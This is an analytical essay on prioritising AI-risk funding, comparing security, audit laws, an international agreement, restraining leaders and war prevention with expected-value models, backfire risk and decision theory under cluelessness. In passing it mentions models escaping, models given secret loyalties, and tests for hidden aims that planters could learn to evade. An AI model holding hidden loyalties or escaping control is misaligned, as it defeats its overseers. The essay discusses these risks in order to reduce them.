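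Investigation takes time as well as money. In the two-state example, waiting for a perfect study is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the good that the money can do by less than about 29%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies evidence that could settle some of the main disputes about AI, such as the share of AI research done by AI systems. The developers have the most informative data on this but do not publish them. If AI that matches people at most valuable work arrives in the late 2020s, the most important decisions may come before the evidence does. The same work therefore recommends deciding in advance which events should change a plan, such as the first AI systems that can finish software projects lasting several weeks without help. A funder can do the same with a grant by paying for a small first stage now and agreeing beforehand which result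 would release the rest of the money.

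## Interventions that could backfire and effects that cannot be foreseen

All five interventions could make the problem worse, but the estimates so far don't reflect this. The three criteria are based on the assumption that extra work helps. The formula R × f × s × p gives a harmful effect only if somebody enters a negative effect size, and all five estimates used positive ones, which shrinkage with a log-normal prior never turns negative.

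### How each intervention could do harm

Chaver thinks it is reasonable to object that better security could concentrate power or lead to a pre-emptive strike. If nobody can steal or leak the weights, a few people in one company or government may have sole use of the most capable AI. Most of this danger is deliberate misuse, which R excludes, so a funder who counts only R will miss most of it. But the highest security level also restricts insiders. If nobody may handle the weights unsupervised, a chief executive who wants to give a model a secret loyalty needs accomplices. This safeguard works only if at least some supervisors don't answer to the chief executive, which a funder can make a condition of the grant.

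Securing AI models against theft could provoke a pre-emptive strike, because a government that can no longer steal a rival's models may see attacking the rival's data centres as its only way to keep up. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started operating, and Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret. But weak security leaves models open to attack too, since spies who can copy weights can often sabotage them. Strong security also takes years to build, which gives governments time to agree on inspections. The danger of a strike seems greatest if one country closes off its data centres suddenly during a crisis.

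Regulation could push development towards less careful places. Suppose an audit law cuts the risk from the developers it covers by 5%, and that development elsewhere is twice as dangerous as theirs was before the law. If a share x of their work moves away, the risk goes from 1 to 0.95 × (1 − x) + 2x, which is an increase if x is above 4.8%. A law that cut the risk by 30% could lose up to 23% of the work before it did net harm. Weak laws are therefore easier to undo, but they also give developers less reason to leave. To escape the Illinois law, a large company would have to give up its customers there as well as move its offices, which it is unlikely to do to avoid a yearly audit. Work is more likely to shift to companies too small for the law to cover.

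If only careful AI developers slow down, less careful rivals may reach dangerous capabilities first. The usual answer is to make the slowdown conditional, so that it ends if important rivals refuse to join or come too close to catching up.

A slowdown could also let unused computing power build up. Suppose treaty members freeze the size of training runs for two years, while the stock of chips doubles each year and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two thirds each year. Effective computing power then grows sixfold a year, so when the freeze ends, a developer can use 36 times as much at once. It would skip the intermediate models in which researchers might have noticed a problem. Members could avoid this by raising the limit in steps and testing models at each one. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips during a freeze, and if the stock of chips stopped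 growing, the jump would be ninefold. Neither stepped limits nor lower chip purchases would prevent a jump if a member suddenly withdrew, so a treaty needs rules for what happens if it collapses. Amodei's proposed waiting periods build up less spare capacity than a freeze because training continues.

Work to prevent war could make leaders more willing to start a crisis, for example if they trust a hotline to stop it from escalating. But a hotline mainly prevents accidental escalation, so a leader who provokes a rival still has to fear a deliberate response. Expert talks could also speed up AI development by spreading technical knowledge, though organisers can limit this risk by keeping model design off the agenda.

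Rules meant to restrain reckless leaders could lead them to conceal more. For example, if the law protects everyone who reports a danger, managers may tell fewer people about dangers. Researchers who publish a test for hidden loyalties in AI systems also show the people who plant those loyalties what they have to evade. To limit these effects, the law can require companies to record safety warnings, and auditors can keep some of their tests secret.

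### Putting harm into the estimate

Let b be the benefit if a project helps, h the harm if it backfires, and q the chance that it backfires:

expected value = (1 − q) × b − q × h

If an intervention has a probability q of causing harm h and otherwise produces benefit b, its expected value is positive as long as q is below b / (b + h). That threshold is 50% if the harm would be as large as the benefit, and about 17% if it would be five times as large.

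Suppose only American developers join a slowdown, and the benefit if it works (b) equals the harm if it backfires (h). If experts put the probability of backfiring (q) anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected value ranges from +0.4b to −0.2b, so we can't tell whether the slowdown would do more good than harm. More careful arithmetic can't settle this, because the experts disagree about q.

The earlier central estimates left out backfire, so they can serve as b. The values of h and q below are illustrative.

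| Intervention | b, in basis points | h | q | Expected value, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.3 | Equal to b | 10–30% | 0.24 to 0.12 |
| Audit law | 0.25 | Half of b | 5–20% | 0.23 to 0.18 |
| International agreement | 0.24 | Equal to b | 10–40% | 0.19 to 0.05 |
| Preventing war | 0.025 | Half of b | 10–30% | 0.021 to 0.014 |
| Restraining leaders | 0.15 | Half of b | 10–30% | 0.13 to 0.08 |

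The agreement has a lower q than the American slowdown because it includes China and verification. All five expected values remain positive, but only because of the values guessed for h and q. If a breakdown of the agreement would do three times as much harm as the agreement would do good, its expected value would be negative at any q above 25%.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think nearly every attempt to do good has unforeseeable effects, because most of an action's effects lie far in the future. Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless version of this problem from a serious one (Greaves, *Cluelessness*, 2016).

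In the harmless version of this problem, you help an old lady across the road. This delays both of you, and then other people, by a few seconds, which eventually changes which children people conceive. Those children's lives matter far more than one road crossing, and their effects won't cancel out. If 10,000 later effects each add or subtract one unit at random, the total has a standard deviation of 100 units. So you have almost no idea whether helping her will turn out for the best.

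You can still expect helping her to do good. Helping her could lead to a future dictator, but it is equally plausible that not helping her could. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, leaving only the benefit you can foresee.

The philosopher James Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of treating possibilities as equally likely whenever we have no reason to favour one, which can give contradictory answers. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, the principle gives a 50% chance of red if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 10% if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that a restricted form of the principle must be right because medical statistics also depends on it, even if nobody has yet worked out the exact restriction.

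Greaves calls the serious version complex cluelessness. It arises when we have some reasons to think one action's unforeseen effects will be better than another's, other reasons to think they will be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and people have respectable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't justify calling them equally strong. The same is true of security for AI. The argument that it prevents theft and the argument that it provokes attacks depend on different facts, so finding both plausible doesn't make q 50%. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks.

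One response is to hold imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probabilities that the evidence allows, such as every q from 0.3 to 0.6. When members of the set disagree, what to do depends on the decision rule. Greaves considers a liberal rule that permits every option in dispute, a restrictive rule that permits none of them, and a rule under which there is no fact about whether each is permissible. She thinks the third rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. But she also points out that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and that most people make these choices without despair, so either funders worry too much or this account doesn't explain what troubles them.

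In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019; journal version 2021) argues more radically that a donor who cares only about the overall good may not have to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500, to a charity that spends an average of $7,500 on granting a sick child's wish. He uses the maximality rule, under which you should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability assignment you consider reasonable. Even a minute effect on the risk of human extinction could outweigh the direct benefits of either charity, so the rule does not require the donor to prefer the foundation if its bed nets slightly raise that risk on some reasonable assignments.

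The argument also applies to giving to AI safety. Mogensen doubts that the rule will require donors to support such work, since there is no good evidence that attempts to shape the distant future succeed. He admits that he can't prove our probabilities should be so widely spread. He is also inclined to believe the usual rankings, but claims that nobody has a satisfactory theory that supports them.

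### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Using a set of probabilities still requires a list of possible outcomes. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that our list is inadequate because we have never thought of many of the relevant futures and can picture the others only vaguely. Someone in 1990 who had never heard of misalignment might have funded faster AI research in order to cure diseases, and thinking harder about the diseases would not have revealed the mistake.

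DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. For consequences across the whole future, our picture is that coarse.

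The overall good therefore gives us no reason to prefer one action over another, but other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

We might hope that an intervention's unknown effects cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new consideration should change what we expect of those still hidden, and that these changes need not balance out. Critics point out that a chess player can have a good reason to protect the king without knowing what a grandmaster would do. DiGiovanni answers such objections by saying that we understand the mechanisms much better in simpler problems, whereas altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their conclusions.

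In August 2026, an Effective Altruism Forum competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges saw some promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds, and they withheld a prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because two of the three judges were Mogensen and DiGiovanni.

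The first step seems the most doubtful when a funder is deciding where to send $10 million. It requires a comparison across all of time, but the funder can have good reason to think that a project will make a catastrophe in the next 20 years less likely without knowing what will happen in a million years.

### Precise guesses

The simplest reply is to choose a number for q anyway. If every value from 0.3 to 0.6 is equally plausible, the average is 0.45, and with b = h the expected value is +0.1b. On that estimate, the funder should go ahead unless the money could do more good elsewhere.

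DiGiovanni objects that picking a single probability is arbitrary, but nobody can say why the endpoints of a range should be 0.3 and 0.6 instead of 0.27 and 0.63. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that imprecise probabilities therefore face the same charge of arbitrariness they were meant to answer. She recommends treating the problem as uncertainty about what to believe.

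Refusing to choose a single probability can also mean missing a guaranteed profit. Mogensen describes two bets offered one after the other. One pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but if the claim's probability is imprecise enough, the maximality rule lets you refuse each bet. Precise guesses avoid this, so they seem the better default for a grant, provided the funder also reports the range. The range matters because an expected value of +0.1b is a much weaker case for funding if it could easily be −0.2b than if everyone accepts the q used to calculate it.

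### Relying on effects we can foresee

A funder could instead ignore effects they have no way to assess. DiGiovanni suggests that people who do this should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits, which could still include AI. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, reducing its probability by 0.3 basis points saves 240,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone in the distant future. But ignoring the far future does not remove the risk of backfire. A pre-emptive strike or a sudden jump after a freeze would happen within years, and a funder can foresee both well enough that they would still have to estimate q.

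*A case for ignoring unawareness* recommends trusting simple, robust arguments over complicated, fragile ones. The argument for security, that thieves may run a dangerous model carelessly, needs few steps. For security to cause a war, a rival must rely on theft, lose access, conclude that it can't catch up otherwise and decide to attack. If each of those four steps has a 50% chance, the chance of war is 6%. DiGiovanni asks why favouring simple arguments should lead to better consequences. Here it helps because every extra step is another chance to be wrong, but extra steps lower only q, the probability of war. A war could still do many times more harm than the security does good. With q at 6%, the project has a negative expected value if the harm h is more than about 15 times the benefit b.

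### Keeping options open

A funder who can stop a harmful project has less to fear from it. Suppose again that b = h, and that the funder would notice a backfire and stop the project in time, before it did any harm, in 80% of cases. Then only a fifth of the harm remains:

expected value = (1 − q) × b − 0.2 × q × b

This is +0.64b at q = 0.3 and +0.28b at q = 0.6, so the project is now worth funding across the whole range, though nobody has learned anything more about q.

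This uncertainty favours work that governments and developers can leave unused or cancel. They can keep a verification device in storage or cancel a pilot data centre. A federal law that overrides state laws is harder to undo, and nobody can withdraw a published method for evading audits. Waiting can also be irreversible, because a donor who waits may miss the vote on a bill or the months in which two governments are willing to talk.

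### Doing acceptably in many scenarios

Another way to avoid depending on q is to compare how the options perform in several scenarios, without first deciding how likely each scenario is. The scores below are illustrative.

| Option | Theft is the main danger | Fear of being shut out is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong security in secret | 10 | −8 |
| Strong security with foreign inspectors | 6 | 1 |
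| No extra security | 0 | 0 |

Secret security has the highest expected score only if the first scenario has a probability above 69%. Security with inspectors beats doing nothing in both scenarios, so a funder can prefer it to doing nothing whatever the probabilities are, even under the maximality rule. Redesigning a project so that it can do less harm is therefore often more useful than arguing about how likely the harm is.

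The method does not fully solve the problem of unawareness, because the table contains only scenarios that somebody thought of. A rule that always picks the option with the best worst case is also too cautious, since adding a sufficiently bad third scenario would make it forbid almost everything. Mogensen notes that a close relative of this rule requires people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct.

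### Tiny probabilities of enormous gains

Another worry is that almost any action that might help prevent extinction could outweigh every ordinary good deed, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gives a 1% chance to a future in which people settle the stars and minds run on computers. That future would contain so many lives that, even at those odds, cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion people.

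The best argument for accepting this is that refusing also leads to odd choices. Suppose you can certainly save 1,000 people, and somebody offers you a 90% chance of saving 10,000 instead. Most people would want to accept. Now repeat the offer, each time cutting the chance by a tenth and multiplying the lives by ten. After 66 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is about one in a thousand. To avoid such a small chance, you have to refuse some swap that looks just as good as the previous ones. Ignoring all probabilities below some limit has a similar flaw. If 1,000 donors each ignore a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a disaster, together they may pass up about a 1% chance of preventing it.

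One objection is that by the end of that series, you have given up 1,000 certain rescues for something that will almost surely save nobody. Another is that a catastrophe happens at most once, so good and bad luck can't average out over many attempts. And when you multiply a tiny probability by a vast payoff, a small error in the probability can greatly change the result. Shrinkage deals with some of these cases, but only if the prior gives enormous effects a low enough probability.

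In a 2023 model of $100 million projects, Rethink Priorities tested how much risk aversion matters. It counted only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years. The projects had a 20% or 90% chance of affecting existential risk and, if they did, a 10% or 45% chance of raising it.

| What the funder wants to avoid | Result |
|---|---|
| Money that achieves nothing or does harm | Even slight aversion gives every project with a 45% chance of backfiring a negative value |
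| Raising the probability of a catastrophe, or leaving it unchanged | Projects likely to work and unlikely to backfire keep a high value; those with a 20% chance of any effect and a 45% chance of backfiring usually become negative under stronger aversion |
| The worst outcomes, such as extinction | Reducing existential risk gains value relative to other causes |

The first result follows from the backfire formula. With b = h and q = 45%, a project has negative value for a funder who counts harm just a quarter more heavily than benefit. With q = 10%, the funder would have to count harm more than nine times as heavily. So for a cautious funder, the chance of backfire matters much more than the low chance of success. The model may also overvalue these projects, because it assumes that all of them do good on average and that the harm from a backfire never exceeds the benefit.

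It also suggests that the estimates for the standard increment are optimistic. Among the projects that the model's author did not call implausible, the largest average reduction was 7.2 basis points per billion dollars. Scaled proportionally from $10 million to $1 billion, the central estimates are 30 basis points for security and 2.5 for war. Only the estimate for war falls within the range of those projects. However, the first $10 million may well achieve more per dollar than a full $1 billion would.

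Whether $10 million has too small an effect to count depends on the estimate used. The estimate of 0.3 basis points for security means a chance of about one in 33,000 of preventing a catastrophe. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as impossible, which would exclude the grant. His rule would also exclude wearing a seat belt on a ten-mile drive in the United States, where the risk of dying is roughly one in 8 million. Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is about 3,000 trillion times smaller than the security estimate.

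The worry hardly applies at the central values, because the grants look worthwhile even to someone who cares only about people alive today. It applies more at the lowest estimate for war, a reduction of 0.00005 basis points, or one chance in 200 million. That saves 40 people in expectation, at $250,000 each. Bed nets would save far more people for the same money, so only a funder who also counts vast numbers of future people could prefer that grant.

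## The five interventions compared

At the central values, spending $10 million on securing AI systems removes 0.3 basis points of risk, compared with 0.25 for audit laws and 0.24 for an international agreement. Each cell in the table shows the low, central and high values from the individual cases, with R at 5%.

| Intervention | f (%) | s (%) | p (%) | Current spending ($ million a year) | Years to effect | Basis points removed |
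|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10 / 30 / 50 | 5 / 20 / 40 | 0.1 / 1 / 3 | 1,000 / 100 / 15 | 5 / 3 / 2 | 0.0025 / 0.3 / 3 |
| Audit law | 20 / 50 / 80 | 0.5 / 5 / 20 | 0.1 / 2 / 5 | 200 / 50 / 15 | 6 / 3 / 2 | 0.0005 / 0.25 / 4 |
| International agreement | 50 / 80 / 95 | 5 / 30 / 60 | 0.01 / 0.2 / 1 | 100 / 30 / 10 | 10 / 5 / 2 | 0.001 / 0.24 / 3 |
| Restraining leaders | 1 / 10 / 25 | 2 / 15 / 40 | 0.1 / 2 / 4 | 100 / 10 / 5 | 8 / 3 / 1 | 0.0001 / 0.15 / 2 |
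| Preventing war | 1 / 10 / 30 | 1 / 5 / 15 | 0.1 / 1 / 3 | 10,000 / 400 / 40 | 10 / 5 / 1 | 0.00005 / 0.025 / 0.7 |

### Checking the top estimate by the other route

For security, the calculation starts with R at 500 basis points. Theft and escape account for 30% of that, or 150 basis points. Reaching the security goal would remove 20% of the 150, or 30 basis points. The money raises the chance of reaching the goal by 1 percentage point, so the expected reduction is 0.3 basis points.

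Multiplying the three criteria gives the same answer as the direct estimate, 150 × 5% × 0.04 = 0.3 basis points, where 5% is the increase in spending and 0.04 is the tractability. The match doesn't confirm the estimate, because the tractability was derived from it. An independent check needs a tractability figure from another source. Hazem assumed that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk, which implies a tractability of 0.072 and a reduction of about 0.5 basis points. The two results are close, given that both rest on guesses.

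With 0.072 for all five interventions and logarithmic returns, audits would remove 1.7 basis points, the agreement 4.4, restraining leaders 1.5 and preventing war 0.04, which puts the agreement first and security fourth. Security's lead in the direct estimates therefore depends entirely on the assumption that laws and treaties are much harder to advance with money. That assumption seems right for a treaty that needs the consent of two governments, but nobody has measured how much harder it is to advance.

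### What the corrections do to the ranking

Shrinkage needs a prior and an error for each estimate. If the low and high values span 90% of the possibilities, the standard deviations run from 0.94 powers of ten for security to 1.31 for restraining leaders. The prior below takes its median of 0.2 basis points from NunoSempere's range for AI safety research, but has a slightly wider standard deviation of 1. The last column also applies the chance of harm, using the midpoint of each range given for q.

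| Intervention | Central estimate | After shrinkage (median) | After shrinkage and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Audit law | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| International agreement | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Restraining leaders | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Preventing war | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Shrinkage alone brings the estimates closer together but barely changes their order. Allowing for harm puts audits first and drops the agreement from third to fourth. War gains the most, but mainly because its prior is borrowed from AI safety researchers. With a prior median a tenth as high, its shrunken estimate would be 0.02.

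After shrinkage, ranking the interventions by mean instead of median changes the order, putting audits first and restraining leaders second. Both have wider ranges than security and the agreement, with a small chance of a very large effect, which raises their means. More than half of each mean comes from outcomes above the high value in the first table, so it would be unwise to rely on the means.

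None of the differences is larger than the uncertainty. If the errors are independent, security has about a 52% chance of being better than audits and about a 57% chance of being better than restraining leaders. Only the twelvefold gap between security and war should influence a decision much, and even there, the chance that security is better is about three in four before shrinkage and two in three after it.

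### What would reverse the order

The date at which AI becomes dangerous matters a great deal for the size of the effects. Suppose the central estimates assume that this happens in five years. Suppose also that each project has a 5% chance of taking effect by the shortest delay in the first table, a 50% chance by the central one and a 95% chance by the longest. Moving the date then gives these reductions, in basis points:

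| Intervention | Danger in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.016 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| Audit law | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| International agreement | 0.024 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Restraining leaders | 0.051 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Preventing war | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

With two years left, restraining leaders ranks first because some of that work is quick. A lawyer can advise a whistleblower next month, whereas a stronger audit law probably wouldn't lead to a first audit within the two years. With ten years, the agreement ranks first. The last column somewhat overstates the case for it, because other funders will spend more in the meantime and China will make more of its own chips, which inspectors would find harder to track.

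Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, hedges against uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a team that works only on what to do if that happens within the next few years, while the funder's other AI teams plan for a range of dates. A small funder cannot staff two teams, but it can prefer projects that produce something useful in the first year and something better later.

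A larger R changes much less. At 20% instead of 5%, every estimate quadruples and the order stays the same, unless R is high for a reason that also affects s. If the risk is high because misalignment is very hard to detect, auditors will miss more of it. If this halved s for audits, their estimate would be 0.5 basis points, while the agreement's would rise to almost 1, provided researchers could make progress in the extra time. If they couldn't, the agreement would lose most of its value too.

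Once a government has committed to acting, preparation becomes more valuable than it was and persuasion less. If an audit law is going to pass anyway, a campaign for it adds nothing, and the money should go to training auditors. For the agreement, if both governments were certain to want limits, the chance of a political window would rise from 20% to 100% and the estimate from 0.24 to 1.2 basis points. But committed governments would also pay their own engineers, which could make the donor's plan less likely to be the decisive one. If that chance fell from 5% to 1%, the estimate would fall back to 0.24.

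Even counting its benefits outside AI, preventing war saves fewer lives in expectation than reducing AI risk directly, unless R is very small. Reducing AI risk by 0.3 basis points saves 240,000 lives in expectation. The same money spent on preventing war saves 20,000 through lower AI risk and 1,000 from the war itself. The two options are equal when R is about 0.02%, far below the superforecasters' 0.38%. If a great-power war would kill 100 million people instead of 10 million, they are equal when R is about 0.2%.

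Counting deliberate misuse of AI has a bigger effect, because it would rank restraining leaders, at 0.39 to 0.87 basis points, above security. But the funder would then have to redo the estimate for security too.

### The unknown most worth resolving

The most valuable thing to learn would be whether Washington and Beijing will be willing to adopt verified limits in time. A funder who knew this in advance would back the agreement if they will, gaining 1.2 basis points, and security if they won't, gaining 0.3. With a 20% chance that they will, the expected gain is 0.48 basis points, compared with 0.3 for choosing security without knowing.

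A funder cannot buy that answer. The next most valuable piece of information is whether a frontier developer will install the security component that the money would pay for, and finding out is nearly free. Security is worth 0.9 basis points if a developer agrees, and otherwise the funder can switch to audits, which are worth 0.25. With a one in three chance of a yes, the expected result is about 0.47 basis points, almost as high as before. The funder should therefore ask the developers first and get their answer in writing.

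Knowing when dangerous AI will arrive would help little. If the three dates in the timing table have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, learning the true date before choosing an intervention would add less than 0.04 basis points. Nearly everything fails when only two years are left, so picking the best option for that case gains almost nothing. This could change if someone designed a much better project for short timelines than any of these five.

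### Why the five figures cannot be added

The central pathway shares add up to 180% because they overlap. For example, a reckless executive, hurried by fear of war, might deploy a system that an auditor would have flagged. Any of three interventions could have stopped that deployment, so it counts towards all three shares even though it can only be stopped once.

The five reductions in R cannot simply be added together. At the high values, if all five intended changes happened, security would remove 20% of R, audits 16%, the agreement 57%, restraining leaders 10% and preventing war 4.5%, for an impossible total of 107.5%. At the central values, the sum is 34.5%, but the total would be about 32% if each change instead removed its share of whatever risk the others left. For a few grants of $10 million, the overlap hardly matters, since two of them are very unlikely to succeed at once.

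Dependence between the interventions matters more. A slowdown fails if someone outside the agreement steals a frontier model's weights and continues developing it. Suppose weak security would halve the agreement's effect, from 120 basis points to 60, and strong security is worth 30 by itself. Their separate effects add up to 90, but together they achieve 150. Security therefore becomes more valuable as an agreement becomes more likely. At a 10% chance of an agreement, the security goal is worth 36 basis points instead of 30.

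Audits can also make security work more valuable by pressing developers to adopt it. The estimate for the security grant assumed a one in three chance that developers would install a new component in time. If auditors had to report publicly on whether it was in place, that chance might double, which would raise the grant's value to 0.6 basis points. Some other work overlaps, so that once auditors test a developer's models for hidden aims, a second group offering the same tests to the company's board adds little.

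### From a ranking to an allocation

A funder with $10 million can simply pick one option. A larger budget runs into diminishing returns, and the rule is then to spend on the best option until its next dollar does no more good than a dollar spent on the second, and so on. With logarithmic returns, the marginal value of intervention i is

aᵢ / (rᵢ + xᵢ)

Here r is what others spend over the two years, x is what the funder adds, and a is set so that the first $10 million achieves the central estimate. On these assumptions, the first $34 million goes to security alone. Audits come next, followed almost immediately by the agreement.

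The table divides $100 million by this rule, first with the central estimates and then with the estimates corrected for thin evidence and harm.

| Intervention | Central estimates | Corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Security | $74 million | $45 million |
| Audit law | $17 million | $50 million |
| International agreement | $9 million | Nothing |
| Restraining leaders | Nothing | $5 million |
| Preventing war | Nothing | Nothing |

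Security gets most of the money in the first column partly because its field is already fairly large, so another $10 million barely lowers the value of the next dollar. The field of restraining leaders is small, so $20 million would double its two-year budget and halve the value of the next dollar. Under the central estimates, work on war gets nothing until the budget reaches about $3.9 billion.

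Choosing the wrong column makes little difference, even though the two splits look very different. If the central estimates are right, the first split removes about 2.6 basis points of risk and the second about 7% less. Putting the whole $100 million into security removes only 3% less than the first split, while dividing it equally among all five interventions removes 29% less. A funder should therefore avoid clearly weaker options and spend little time on the exact proportions among the stronger ones.

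### Dividing money between world views

Some funders also spread their money because they are unsure what they should be trying to achieve. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes dividing resources between sets of assumptions about what matters morally and how change happens. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* gives the example of people who think a chicken has essentially no moral significance compared with a human and others who think it matters at least 1–10% as much. More data will not settle this disagreement, which can decide whether work against factory farming looks worthless or far better than saving human lives.

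Coefficient Giving uses four world views: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. So in a year when it expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, it has also set aside $175 million for opportunities that GiveWell, which works mostly on health in poor countries, recommends.

Coefficient Giving itself raises a good objection to splitting money between views. Investors diversify because a bad year can ruin them, but a philanthropist cannot go bankrupt in the same sense and should care about the expected total. Anyone who knew which view was right would put everything behind it. Coefficient Giving replies that some moral views have no common scale, so there is no expected total to maximise, though it calls this position controversial. It also argues on practical grounds that each view has only a few excellent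 opportunities, and that a funder with experience in several fields can move quickly when its beliefs change.

Splitting money between the four views does not tell a funder how to choose among the five interventions, because all five fall mainly within the catastrophic-risk view. But people within that view disagree about what to count. Suppose a foundation assigns 60% of its $100 million to trustees who count only misaligned AI, 20% to trustees who also count misuse, and 20% to trustees who doubt that AI is dangerous and care most about war. The first group would spend $50 million on security, $7 million on audits and $3 million on the agreement. The second might spend its $20 million on restraining leaders, and the third might spend its $20 million on preventing war. By the first group's measure, this arrangement achieves about a quarter less than the best split.

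That loss is easier to justify for the second group than for the third, because whether to count misuse depends on what the foundation is for. The third group concerns whether AI is dangerous, which is a question of fact. A foundation that is unsure of the answer can average over the possibilities, as with any other uncertain input, so it doesn't need to give each answer its own budget. The third group's money would need a practical justification, such as building expertise that the foundation may want later.

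Coefficient Giving says that dividing money this way suits its size, and that smaller donors can sensibly stay within one area.

### A donor, a security engineer and a legislative aide

The ranking applies to money, which anyone can move from one field to another. Skills and contacts are harder to move, so people with different careers should often choose different interventions even if they agree on every number.

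A donor with $10 million and no special knowledge should start with an audit law or security, the options that look best after correction, and choose between them based on the developers' answer. A donor who spent 20 years in Chinese diplomacy may do better with the agreement, because they can tell which meetings are useful.

An experienced security engineer can work on the problem directly or donate from a better-paid job. The increment pays 20 people for two years, so each contributes 0.015 basis points on average. If she earned $500,000 a year elsewhere and gave away a fifth of it, her $200,000 in donations over those two years would buy 0.006 basis points. On these figures, direct work is 2.5 times as good as donating, or five times as good if people with her experience are so scarce that the increment pays for only ten. But if she takes a job from somebody who would have done it 80%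 as well, her own contribution falls to 0.003 basis points, and she would do more good by keeping the better-paid job and donating.

Coefficient Giving thinks people are currently the scarcer resource. It says that staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. This favours engineers who are willing to start something new over those who apply for popular posts.

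A legislative aide may be unable to improve data-centre security but can draft legislation. If the aide's work on a stronger audit law raises its chance of taking effect in time by one percentage point, that is worth 0.125 basis points, the same as $5 million of donations to the same cause. Most aides will never have this opportunity, but those on the right committee may have it for a few weeks. Leaving then for a two-year course in computer security, just because security ranks first in a table, would be a mistake.

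### How the estimates compare with published ones

At the central values, one basis point costs between $33 million (security) and $400 million (preventing war), if costs scale in proportion. Published figures for this cost measure different things, such as what a basis point is worth and what it costs to buy. NunoSempere illustrates the difference with headphones. A good pair is worth $6,000 or more to him because it makes him so much more productive, but he would be foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, saving the world may be worth trillions, but a funder should ask what the best available project costs.

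He proposes three thresholds. The first is all the money available for reducing existential risk, which he put at $3–15 billion, divided by all the risk, which he put at 7–30%. The result is about $5.4 million per basis point. Anything cheaper deserves enthusiastic funding, because at that price the community could afford to remove the whole risk. The second is the cost of ordinary technical research on AI safety, with a median of $26.7 million per basis point. For the third, he imagines a project that employs 10–100 million people for 5–50 years and takes the risk from 100% to zero, which comes to about $3 billion per basis point. He would refuse to fund anything more expensive than that.

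He also lists other people's figures. Linch, a forum writer, suggested $100 million to $1 billion per basis point in 2021, based on a feeling for the available grants. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. NunoSempere thinks that number was a bar for beating global health charities, so it is weak evidence of what a basis point costs.

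| Estimate | Cost per basis point | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, fund enthusiastically | $5.4 million | 185 |
| NunoSempere, technical research (median) | $26.7 million | 37 |
| Security, audits, agreement and leaders, central | $33–67 million | 15–30 |
| Linch | $100 million–$1 billion | 1–10 |
| Rethink Priorities, default values, recalculated | $133–333 million | 3–7.5 |
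| Preventing war, central | $400 million | 2.5 |
| NunoSempere, refuse to fund | $3 billion | 0.3 |
| Cotra | $20 billion | 0.05 |

The first four interventions look better here than in most published estimates, but much of the difference comes from scale. On a logarithmic curve, a billion dollars would remove about 11 basis points (instead of 30) if spent on security, 6 if spent on audits and 1.5 if spent on restraining leaders. These figures are close to those of Linch and Rethink Priorities.

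None of the five interventions beats the median for technical research. This is a weak reason to consider funding that research instead, because NunoSempere's range for it runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. He wrote the thresholds years before he published them in July 2026, and the first should rise as more money becomes available, reaching $27 million with five times as much. At their low values, all five interventions cost more than $3 billion per basis point, so by his rule a pessimist should fund none of them.

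### Where the largest funders put their money

No major funder publishes how it divides its spending between security, audits, treaties, leadership and war. The best overview is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where people post public funding proposals. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Relevant priorities |
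|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, security, training people, policy |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Model safety, defence against cyber and biological attacks |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Frontier AI; a separate fund for nuclear weapons policy |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Cooperation in Asia, including China; governance in Europe |
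| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly existential risk from AI |

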